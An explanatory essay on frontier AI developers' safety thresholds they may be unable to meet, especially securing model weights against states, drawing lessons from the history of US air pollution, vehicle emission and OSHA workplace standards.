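# Frontier AI Safety Thresholds That Developers Cannot Meet

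## What it means that a developer cannot meet a safety threshold

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they name abilities that would make a model dangerous and set out the protections they promise to apply once a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by the end of 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers based on what their models can do.

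Developers made some safety commitments before anyone knew whether they could keep them. A developer may have promised to protect a sufficiently powerful model from theft by a foreign state, then discover when such a model is nearly finished that it does not know how, or that it knows how but has run out of time. The word "cannot" needs care in such cases because a company in difficulty has good reason to use it loosely.

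### From the test to the decision

A developer starts a framework with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping a small group with undergraduate biology training produce a pathogen. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The developer then runs evaluations, tests meant to bring out the most that a model can do. If the model falls below the threshold, work continues as before. If it reaches the threshold, the developer must meet the matching safeguard standard, which might require filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the model itself.

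The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, describes a further threshold in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Under it, a developer that has installed its safeguards must still judge whether they reduce the risk enough to release the model or train it further. If they do not, the developer holds the model back. Whether it must halt release, development, or both depends on its policy. OpenAI bars the release of a "High" model until safeguards suffice, and for a "Critical" model it also requires them during development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development.

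Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them as promises that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. (Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its policy.) These commitments appeal because a developer can put off spending on protections that no existing model needs, while still committing to have them when they matter. But this works only if somebody can produce Y by the time a model has X.

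A developer can always keep an if-then commitment by stopping development. "Cannot meet" must therefore mean that the developer cannot supply the required safeguard while continuing development. When a company calls a requirement impossible, it usually means impossible without halting, even though it promised to halt if it could not supply the safeguard.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

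A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but it doesn't specify how much danger anyone is prepared to accept. That requires a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

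When Koessler and colleagues looked, AI developers appeared to have no risk thresholds, which is understandable because risk is hard to estimate. It depends on the model, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are and how well society has prepared. Past incidents are few, so estimates rest largely on modelling and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. Because capabilities are much easier to test, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

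A capability threshold and a safeguard standard can both be defined by a limit on risk. Let R(c, s) be the expected harm from a model with capability c under safeguards s, and let R* be the most harm that society will accept. The capability threshold is the lowest c at which R(c, s₀) exceeds R*, where s₀ stands for ordinary protections. The safeguard standard is the weakest s that brings R(c, s) back down to R*. Companies cannot calculate these values so precisely today, and Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of thresholds and safeguards without dictating it. A developer can also pick c and s by judgement, without setting R*, but then it cannot know whether its cyber and biology thresholds represent even roughly the same level of danger.

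*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) warns that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean the ability alone, while others include the protections it requires. "Lowering the threshold" could therefore mean requiring protections for weaker models, which makes a policy stricter, or requiring less protection, which makes it laxer.

### Four senses of "cannot meet"

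One example is the requirement that a developer protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from a state's intelligence service. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

A developer may be unable to meet a safety threshold because nobody knows how. In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded the protection of model weights on a five-step scale. They judged the top step, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, "currently not possible", a phrase that Anthropic (2026) quoted when it announced a rewritten policy. Such judgements can become outdated. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built facilities at that top level, with strict partitions, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction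 and formally verified protocols between the parts. A design is far from a working building, and this one is only for running models that are already trained, but it weakens the claim that nobody would know where to begin.

A method can also come too late. In February 2026, Karnofsky reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve security against state attackers in that time, short of pausing development or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the related problem of protecting the algorithmic ideas behind a model, helps show why. It lists isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting and separate supply chains among the measures that strong state adversaries could make necessary,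 and some of these might take years to prepare. However, an if-then commitment falls due when a model reaches the specified capability, and the developer has a large say in when that happens, so a firm's lack of time is partly a result of its own pace of development.

Developers usually say they cannot slow down to meet a threshold because their rivals would not. In this sense of "cannot", a firm could develop the safeguard if it took the time, but it would lose its place at the frontier. Karnofsky thought the measures needed against the best-resourced states were incompatible, in the near term, with being a fast-moving AI company, and he did not think Anthropic should slow down alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes the same position, recommending strong protections to the whole industry without binding the company to them unilaterally. Because the obstacle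 is competition, a rule that held every serious competitor to the same standard would remove most of it without any advance in engineering. This claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since it rests on a firm's own forecast of what its rivals would do, and the firm has an interest in making that forecast pessimistic.

Finally, even if a developer installs everything the experts advise and the safeguards work, it cannot prove that it has kept the intelligence service out. A skilled thief may leave no trace, so a clean record fits a sound defence and an undetected theft equally well. Nor can the developer commission a hostile state to attack in earnest as a test. Anthropic allows for this in its industry-wide recommendation, which is that a developer should make a "strong argument" that the theft of weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Safety engineers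 call such a written argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that developers commit to producing one at several stages of a model's life.

It can also be hard to prove whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

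These obstacles call for different remedies. Research can supply a missing method, but it doesn't help a firm that fears its competitors. An agreement among competitors gives firms more time without making it possible to prove that a safeguard works. Weight security involves all of these obstacles at once, so a company can cite whichever sounds most respectable and say that the security is impossible rather than expensive.

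### What "adjusting a threshold" can change

A developer or regulator that responds by adjusting a threshold may be changing the capability that triggers the duty, the safeguard required, the deadline, or the proof required that the safeguard works. To compare these changes, suppose that once a model can do the work of a top research team, a framework requires the developer to secure its weights against a state's intelligence service before using the model any further, and requires a reliable outside reviewer to confirm that it has done so. Suppose also that today's protection is good enough against criminals but leaves a 20 per cent chance each year that a state steals the weights, that the required protection cuts this to 2 per cent, and that one theft in a hundred ends in catastrophe. The rule as written then allows a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000.

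| What changes | The rule after the change | Yearly risk accepted for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As written | 1 in 5,000 |
| Capability | The duty starts only when a model can replace a developer's whole research staff | 1 in 500 |
| Safeguard | The developer must secure the weights against criminal groups | 1 in 500 |
| Date | The protection is due eighteen months after the model crosses the line | 1 in 500 for eighteen months, then 1 in 5,000 |
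| Proof | The developer explains why it believes that the protection works | About 1 in 900, if half of such explanations are wrong and the protection is then no better than today's |

No version of the rule mentions a probability. The choice of c and s implies the accepted risk, R* in the notation above, so an edit to either one changes R* without stating the change. Someone comparing the old text with the new would find a sharper definition, a more practical security standard, a transition period or a simpler review. They would have to redo the calculation to notice that the accepted risk had risen, in some rows tenfold.

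Real changes to a threshold can be harder to interpret than hypothetical ones. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set its upper weapons threshold at a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The equivalent threshold in the 2026 version is a model with which a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The wording alone does not show whether the threshold rose or fell.

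The risk a developer accepts can rise while the wording of its threshold stays the same. Some developers count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the risk from rivals' existing models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that small increases, each tolerable by this measure, can add up to "risk creep".

Adjusting a threshold is not always a concession. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely this was, which can set the capability threshold too low. Raising it would then correct a mistake and leave the accepted risk at the level it should have been. They also allow developers to take the cost of safeguards into account by openly setting a higher risk threshold, so that everyone can see what is being traded away. Outsiders can compare a revised rule with a risk limit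 stated in advance, although Koessler and colleagues concede that such a limit also tempts companies to understate their risk estimates. A developer could also loosen its requirements less openly. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said it could have defined its higher safeguard levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether companies and regulators come to ignore, postpone or weaken requirements that developers cannot meet. The second is whether that would be a reason to change the requirements. Evidence of how companies and regulators have behaved can do much to answer the first question, but it cannot answer the second, because a limit that nobody meets may still correctly mark where the danger begins.

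## How unreachable standards lose force

The longest record of requirements that nobody could meet comes from pollution law. In 1970 the United States Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that regulators had to protect public health whether or not industry yet knew how. Regulators never issued some of the required rules, and others kept their limits but not their deadlines. Later European limits on diesel exhaust took effect on schedule but cleaned the air far less than the limits implied. The best evidence that such requirements can still work also comes from pollution law, since American car makers ended up fitting a device that they had told the government they could not supply in time.

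### Rules that regulators did not issue

Section 112 of the Act dealt with hazardous air pollutants, substances such as asbestos that cause death or serious illness. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to list each one and then limit emissions to a level that "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". After listing a substance, the agency had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make it final. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply. Citizens could sue the agency if it missed its deadlines. Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985) describes this as a deliberate break with the older practice of trusting expert regulators to use their discretion.

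The words "margin of safety" caused the difficulty. Almost every pollutant EPA listed was a carcinogen for which scientists could not identify a harmless dose. If any exposure carries some risk, an ample margin of safety seems to require zero emissions, which for many substances would have meant closing the plants.

By 1976 EPA had regulated asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride, and Graham attributes those rules largely to lawsuits by environmental groups. Then the work almost stopped. Under President Carter, EPA listed three more substances, proposed limits for one and completed none. Under Anne Gorsuch, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1983, it listed no substances and proposed or completed no limits, while thirty-seven "priority" pollutants remained under study. EPA had regulated seven substances in twenty years when Congress replaced the scheme in 1990.

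Officials stalled at the listing stage, where they still had a choice. Listing a substance committed them to a rule they thought they could not defend, so they had good reason to keep studying it. Graham describes "reasonably well-intentioned public servants" who worried excessively about the scientific basis for listing and put off decisions on clear carcinogens. For acrylonitrile, which he calls a known human carcinogen, EPA apparently planned to avoid section 112 altogether and seek agreements with state agencies. The standard stayed on the statute book, and nobody had to propose weakening it. An AI developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can face the same pressure, since that finding also triggers duties.

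EPA could not avoid deciding how to regulate vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. The agency estimated that emissions from uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. In 1975 it considered two readings of its duty: ban all emissions, which might close an entire industry, or require the best available control technology wherever closure would cost far more than the remaining risk justified. It chose the technology and expected emissions to fall by 95 per cent.

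This was a large gain for people living near the plants, but EPA never said whether the remaining 5 per cent was safe. When an environmental group sued, the agency settled by agreeing to propose tighter limits and an eventual goal of zero. It published the proposal in 1977 but never finalized it, and withdrew it in 1985, partly because no technology had reliably done better than the existing rule required.

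The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A panel sided with the agency in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), but the full court disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). During argument, the judges had asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly too much. The judges concluded that EPA had based its decision on technology rather than health.

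The judges told EPA to make two separate decisions. It first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable based on health alone. It could then consider cost and feasibility when deciding how much further to reduce emissions to provide an ample margin of safety. The judges also rejected the environmentalists' view that uncertainty required zero emissions. They reasoned that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. But if EPA could find no acceptable level, it had to set the limit at zero.

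Koessler and colleagues likewise want AI developers to decide first what risk is acceptable. The ruling also pushed EPA to put numbers on its judgement. Travis (1988) reports that benzene was the first carcinogen to go through the new procedure, and that the agency proposed four values for acceptable risk from different benzene sources. By then section 112 was seventeen years old, and Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blame much of the section's poor record on the unresolved dispute over which factors the agency could consider.

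### Whether strictness caused the delay

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), policy analyst John Mendeloff argues that making each rule too strict leaves the public with too few rules, because a very strict rule needs more evidence to survive in court, attracts more lawsuits from industry and ties up scarce scientific staff. Officials who expect any rule to be severe may also decide that having no rule is better.

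Mendeloff imagined an agency issuing five new standards a year that each cut exposure by 50 per cent, instead of the one it now issues, which cuts exposure by 95 per cent. If the substances were equally harmful, the five standards would prevent more than two and a half times as much harm. They would probably also cost less per death avoided, because the last part of a reduction tends to be the most expensive. Cutting workers' exposure to acrylonitrile from 20 parts per million to 2 cost an average of about $3.5 million per death avoided, and he thought the final step, from 3 parts per million to 2, cost at least twice that.

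Politics could also limit the total cost of regulation. People who would accept a rule that cost industry $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers might object to spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per life saved is the same. An agency that imposes a few very strict rules would then have less room to impose others.

Mendeloff had some direct evidence. The vinyl chloride rule came almost three years after researchers found that the gas causes cancer in humans, partly because the agency was reluctant either to defy section 112 or to close an industry. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, the only major rule that industry did not challenge in court was less strict than technology allowed. But he conceded that the empirical case was much weaker than the conceptual one, and OSHA is an awkward example for his argument.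 Its statute took feasibility into account, yet by 1981 OSHA had regulated only twenty-three health hazards, fourteen of them in a single proceeding. Mendeloff answered that OSHA had usually sought the strictest standard it could defend, a theme that *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (Mendeloff, 1988) took up at book length. He also listed causes unrelated to strictness, including the difficulty of starting a new agency and a shortage of good staff.

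Inaction during the Gorsuch years probably had more to do with her administration's dislike of regulation than with the wording of section 112. The Carter years are harder to explain that way, so they are better evidence for Mendeloff's view. Even if he was right about the cause, his remedy of laxer standards would make it easier for an agency to write more rules without requiring it to. Mendeloff himself asked why industry would agree to more rules once it had secured weaker ones.

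John Dwyer, a legal scholar, blamed legislators for passing laws that are, in a phrase Giovinazzo quotes, "more symbolic than functional". In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), he argued that a politician who votes for complete safety gets the credit at once and leaves the agency to decide whose factory must close. The agency cannot apply the law literally, so it delays or quietly turns the law into something workable. Every compromise then looks like a betrayal, which makes it harder to discuss the costs honestly.

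Mendeloff counted the rules that were never issued, while Dwyer was concerned that nobody had openly decided how much risk to accept. The vinyl chloride rule fits Dwyer's account well, since EPA allowed 5 per cent of the emissions without ever calling that level safe. Yet environmental groups could sue EPA only because Congress's symbolic wording imposed duties that the agency was failing to perform, and without those lawsuits it might have regulated even fewer substances.

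### Deadlines that moved

For cars, Congress left much less to the agency. It required manufacturers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90 per cent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. This was a technology-forcing standard, one set beyond current technology to make firms develop what is missing. Earlier laws, passed in 1965 and 1967, had required federal limits to match what was technologically feasible, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls.

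The 1970 law included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had made every good-faith effort and shown that the technology was unavailable, and a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated otherwise. Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. EPA had data from about 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles that the law covered. The Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger companies might meet the limits under certain conditions. EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspension.

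He relied on a prediction his staff had made by multiplying each company's emissions after 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate emissions at 50,000. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit found too many unexplained assumptions in this method. The agency had used factors of about 0.8 for Ford, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy had used 2.5. General Motors had barely tested the most promising kind of catalyst, so EPA took exhaust readings from GM cars without catalysts and applied the efficiency of devices tested mainly on Fords. EPA based its prediction for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

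The court also compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If EPA granted a suspension and the technology turned out to be ready, the environmental harm would be small, because cars for the 1974 model year already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If EPA refused and the technology was not ready, the economic damage could be grave. Strict limits might even increase pollution for a time, if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The court sent the case back to EPA.

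In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim limits. These were tighter in California, where people bought about a tenth of the country's new cars (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973).

| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars (no limit) | 8.7 | 87 |
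| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim federal limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas before it leaves the car, on every new passenger car sold there. Manufacturers had warned that fitting the devices to all their models at once could halt production. Starting in California would let them learn to mass-produce converters before the whole country needed them.

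More delays followed. In June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to extend the existing limits from 1977 until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). In a fact sheet, the White House (1975) justified the extension by citing fuel economy and newly recognised health risks from the converters. That September a White House official met four car makers separately to discuss suspensions of two, three or five years (Gorog, *Meeting with Automotive Representatives on Emission Standards*, 1975). Congress eventually postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, with some waivers for carbon monoxide.

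The limits thus took effect five and six years late. But by the 1975 model year, the original target date, most new American cars had catalytic converters, and that year's interim limits had halved the emissions allowed from a new car. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that car makers typically opposed emission rules as infeasible or too costly, and that in most cases regulators phased the rules in gradually or the rules had only a modest effect on vehicle costs. The report found only a minor effect on total new car sales in 1975 and from 1979 to 1981, when limits tightened sharply.

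This is strong evidence against treating a missed deadline as proof that a standard has failed. The companies were right that they could not meet the 1975 limits across their fleets on time, but the limits still seem to have moved them faster than the feasibility-based rules of the 1960s had. How much faster is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the decade with a moderate standard. The case also had advantages that other technology-forcing standards may lack. Engineers already had working catalysts, though they still needed durability, suitable fuel and experience of mass production. Regulators could measure the result in grams per mile. Two Japanese companies were preparing to sell cars with engines that met low limits without a catalyst, which made it harder to call the goal impossible.

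### Threats to shut an industry down

If the largest American manufacturers had failed to meet the 1975 limits and the limits had not been suspended, EPA would have had the legal power to stop them from selling cars. The judges in the International Harvester case wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown looked likely.

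A threat to close firms that miss a safety threshold is meant to make them prepare before the deadline. If they arrive unprepared, closing them causes large losses for workers, customers and the government itself, and can no longer change what the firms did in the preceding years. A government that considers only the consequences from that point on will relent, and firms that foresee this have less reason to prepare. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent.

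A regulator's threat to close a firm is more believable when the firm's rivals can supply the market. EPA made a version of this argument against International Harvester, whose light trucks could not meet emission limits, saying other companies could satisfy the basic demand for new cars. The court did not accept that Congress had meant to remove such trucks from sale, and held that the limits applied only to passenger cars. If every major firm fails together, a regulator can hardly close any of them, so competitors share an interest in moving slowly.

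Relaxing a limit late may even hurt a firm that moved quickly to meet it. George Allen, an EPA official, had defended the agency's refusal to suspend the limits by arguing that it could always relax them later if nobody met them. But the judges noted that Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and that if General Motors failed, the government would probably relax the limits to the level General Motors could reach. Ford would then have spent money preparing for a stricter limit than anyone had to meet, and its cleaner cars would have performed worse than its rival's. The court therefore preferred an early, limited suspension to relaxing the limits later.

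When an AI developer promises to halt if it lacks a required safeguard, it threatens to shut itself down. A government could threaten to shut down one developer more credibly than EPA could threaten to shut down the car industry, because a country could more easily do without the developer. But if the developer carried out its own threat, it would suffer most of the loss itself, just when its model had become most valuable.

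### Why firms prepare even when they expect relief

Car makers usually know more than a regulator about what they can invent. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) uses game theory to study how they can exploit this. If the regulator judges what is possible by firms' progress, a firm can win an easier standard by spending less on research, because its disappointing results then serve as evidence that the standard is infeasible.

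*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, considers a different uncertainty. Everyone in the model knows what compliance costs, but the firm does not know whether the government will give way. The firm can improve its product early, by an amount F that costs aF², or late, by an amount H that costs bH². Late improvement is more expensive, so b is larger than a. If each unit of improvement is worth v to society, the best early improvement is F* = v/2a, the best late improvement is H* = v/2b, and the best standard, S*, is their sum.

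A government that is willing to revise the standard at the last minute will ask for H* on top of whatever the firm has already done. Early work earns the firm no reduction in this final demand, so a firm that is certain of relief does none. Now suppose that relief has probability p and that otherwise the full standard applies. The firm chooses F to minimise its expected cost:

aF² + p·bH*² + (1 − p)·b(S* − F)²

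The answer is F = k(p)·F*, where

k(p) = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b).

Here k is the share of the best early investment that the firm actually makes. It equals 1 if relief is impossible and 0 if relief is certain, and it falls slowly at first and then faster as relief becomes more likely. If b is three times a, the firm still makes 80 per cent of the investment when it sees an even chance of relief, half when it sees an 80 per cent chance, and about 17 per cent when it sees a 95 per cent chance. Being caught unprepared is so expensive that the firm invests early even when refusal is fairly unlikely.

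This helps explain why car makers complained, won delays and still installed converters. Kleit also argues that they could not count on relief. The officials who enforce a rule answer to a congressional committee whose members often sought their seats because they wanted the rule, so the officials prefer to enforce it even when the country as a whole would gain from relief. A president may want to intervene but be too weak or too busy to overrule them.

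A government that grants relief once also gets a reputation for it, so the firm expects relief again and doesn't invest early to meet the next standard. A government that cares about later standards may therefore refuse, provided that the firm has already done enough work that refusing would do little harm. A government facing an election may care less about the future and grant relief. In 1984 and 1985, car makers asked for relief from fuel economy standards. The government granted it only at the start of the model years concerned, when they could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold.

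Kleit assumes that the firm can always reach the standard if it pays enough, so his result has little bearing on a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

### Limits met on paper

Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut the legal limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars from 0.50 grams per kilometre to 0.08. New models had to pass a laboratory test before sale, and they did. In *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compiled on-road measurements from portable instruments fitted to fifteen diesel cars. Average on-road emissions were about seven times the newest European limit. The organisation estimated that on-road emissions had fallen by about 40 per cent since 2000, while the legal limit had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

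Some of this gap came from fraud. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. Much of the rest came from the test itself, which was short, gentle and predictable, so manufacturers could tune an engine for it. Many also programmed their cars to weaken the exhaust controls in cold weather, which they said was necessary to protect the engine.

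These limits were probably not infeasible in the strongest sense, since a few of the cars met them or came close on the road. Complying everywhere would have raised costs or reduced fuel economy or convenience, and the weak test let companies avoid most of this while still getting the benefits of compliance. Combining a strict limit with a weak test also misled the public in a way that a postponement does not. Anyone could see that the American limits for 1975 had been postponed, but official European certificates recorded the cars as compliant.

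From 2017 the EU also tested cars on real roads. It kept the laboratory limit at 0.08 but initially allowed new models to emit 2.1 times that amount in the road test. Measuring actual driving gave regulators a more accurate picture of emissions, but they had also accepted that cars would exceed the official limit.

### Strictness and the chance that a rule holds

A simple model illustrates when a strict rule is worth its lower chance of survival. A rule's expected protection is B × q, where B is the protection it provides if firms follow it and q is the chance that it holds. A strict rule with B = 90 and q = 0.2 has an expected protection of 18, while a moderate rule with B = 50 and q = 0.8 has an expected protection of 40. The strict rule provides more expected protection than the moderate one only if its q exceeds 40/90, or about 0.44.

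These numbers are invented, and q is not a fixed property of a rule. It depends partly on whether firms prepare, which in turn depends on what they think the regulator will do. Let x be the chance that firms are ready by the deadline, and e the chance that the regulator insists on the rule if they are not. Then

q = x + (1 − x)e.

To see how the two might interact, suppose that x equals the share of the best early investment in Kleit's formula, the chance of relief is 1 − e, and late improvements cost three times as much as early ones. This crudely treats investment as a chance of success, but it shows how the strict rule's prospects could change.

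| Chance that the regulator insists (e) | Chance that firms are ready (x) | Chance that the strict rule holds (q) | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.22 | 19 |
| 12.5% | 36% | 0.44 | 40 |
| 25% | 57% | 0.68 | 61 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.90 | 81 |

On these assumptions, raising the chance of enforcement from one in twenty to one in four more than triples the protection from the strict rule. The moderate rule would also become more likely to hold, but its protection can never exceed 50. Someone who finds that strict rules usually collapse could therefore be wrong to recommend weaker ones, because a modest improvement in enforcement would have done more good.

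If no amount of investment can make firms ready, x is close to zero and q is almost equal to e, so the strict rule holds only if the regulator is prepared to stop the activity. For the strict rule to beat the moderate rule's 40, the regulator would have to be willing to stop the activity about 44 per cent of the time, which was never plausible for an industry as large as car making in the 1970s.

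The model also assumes that a rule gives no protection once it fails. If L is the protection that remains after the strict rule fails, the rule's expected protection is 90q + L(1 − q). With q still at 0.2, the strict rule gives more expected protection than the moderate one when L exceeds 27.5. The car standard had such a fallback, because the interim limits for 1975 were about half the 1974 limits and led to converters on California's cars. Section 112 set no limit for the pollutants that EPA never listed.

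## How other laws build feasibility into a standard

Section 112 required EPA to make the air safe but gave it no way to openly consider what industry could achieve. In the same year, 1970, Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which directs OSHA to limit toxic substances in workplaces so that no employee suffers material harm to health, but only "to the extent feasible". According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, Congress added the phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original bill could be used to close every business in the nation.

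American drinking water law, the Clean Air Act as amended in 1990 and British safety law account for feasibility in other ways. Under each, someone has to determine what firms can do. The firms know the most about this and usually benefit from a low estimate.

### Workplace limits

The 1970 Act did not define "feasible", and the Supreme Court first had to settle when OSHA could regulate at all. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that because no safe dose was known, the limit should be the lowest that industry could meet. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said OSHA must first show that existing exposures posed a significant risk. As rough markers, he suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water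 was plainly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour might well be.

A year later the court considered OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) cites studies indicating that at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the disease. In the U.S. Supreme Court's cotton dust case (1981), textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the costs of its limit were reasonably related to the benefits. The court rejected this argument. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore has to find a significant risk, then reduce it until it is no longer significant or industry can do no more. Mendeloff thought the ruling might reduce protection overall,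 and expected OSHA to get around it partly by choosing which risks to call significant.

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit reviewed OSHA's decision to cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, half the level the agency first proposed. The court said OSHA must prove two kinds of feasibility, technological and economic.

OSHA may treat a limit as technologically feasible even if only the most advanced plants have reached it, and only in some operations some of the time. It may even set a limit that no plant has reached, if it allows reasonable time and has substantial evidence that companies "acting vigorously and in good faith" could develop the technology. OSHA must show that engineers have at least conceived of methods that would probably work and that the industry could generally adopt, but it doesn't have to name the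 exact device.

Under the economic test, a limit is feasible if the industry would survive it, even if costs are heavy and some firms close, especially those that have lagged behind their rivals in protecting workers. A limit is infeasible if it threatens to cause "massive dislocation" in the industry or undermine its competitive stability. The judges added that OSHA can help preserve competition by giving competing firms the same deadline.

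They also admitted that the reasoning was somewhat circular, since OSHA may not learn whether a new method works until industry has tried it, so they shifted the burden of proof. Once OSHA has supported its prediction with evidence, the law presumes that the limit is feasible. An employer can rebut this later, when it applies for a temporary exemption or defends itself against a penalty, but it must first install controls up to the limits of current knowledge and its own finances. OSHA may also use an industry's cost estimate after correcting it, for instance by removing the cost of equipment that firms have already installed.

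OSHA gave industries different amounts of time to reach the lead limit through engineering and changes in working practices. Its 1978 schedule held all of them to 200 micrograms at the start.

| Industry | Time to reach 100 µg/m³ | Time to reach 50 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Primary lead smelting | 3 years | 10 years |
| Secondary smelting, mainly of scrap | 3 years | 5 years |
| Lead-acid batteries | 2 years | 5 years |
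| Electronics, printing, paint and can making | No interim step | 1 year |

Workers were protected before the ten-year phase-in ended. OSHA (1981) recounts that the courts let the agency enforce the exposure limit itself from March 1979, along with air monitoring, medical checks and the removal of workers with too much lead in their blood. The phase-in gave employers more time for the hardest engineering, and they could use respirators, a cruder safeguard, until they had rebuilt their plants.

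For some industries the wait became much longer. The judges upheld the whole standard for smelters, battery makers and several others, but found too little evidence that other industries could meet it and sent OSHA's feasibility findings for those industries back. Six industries challenged OSHA's new findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991). OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1995) eventually gave makers of brass and bronze ingots a looser limit of 75 micrograms and six years to meet it. OSHA's timetable puts full compliance for all employers in May 2003, twenty-five years after the agency issued the standard.

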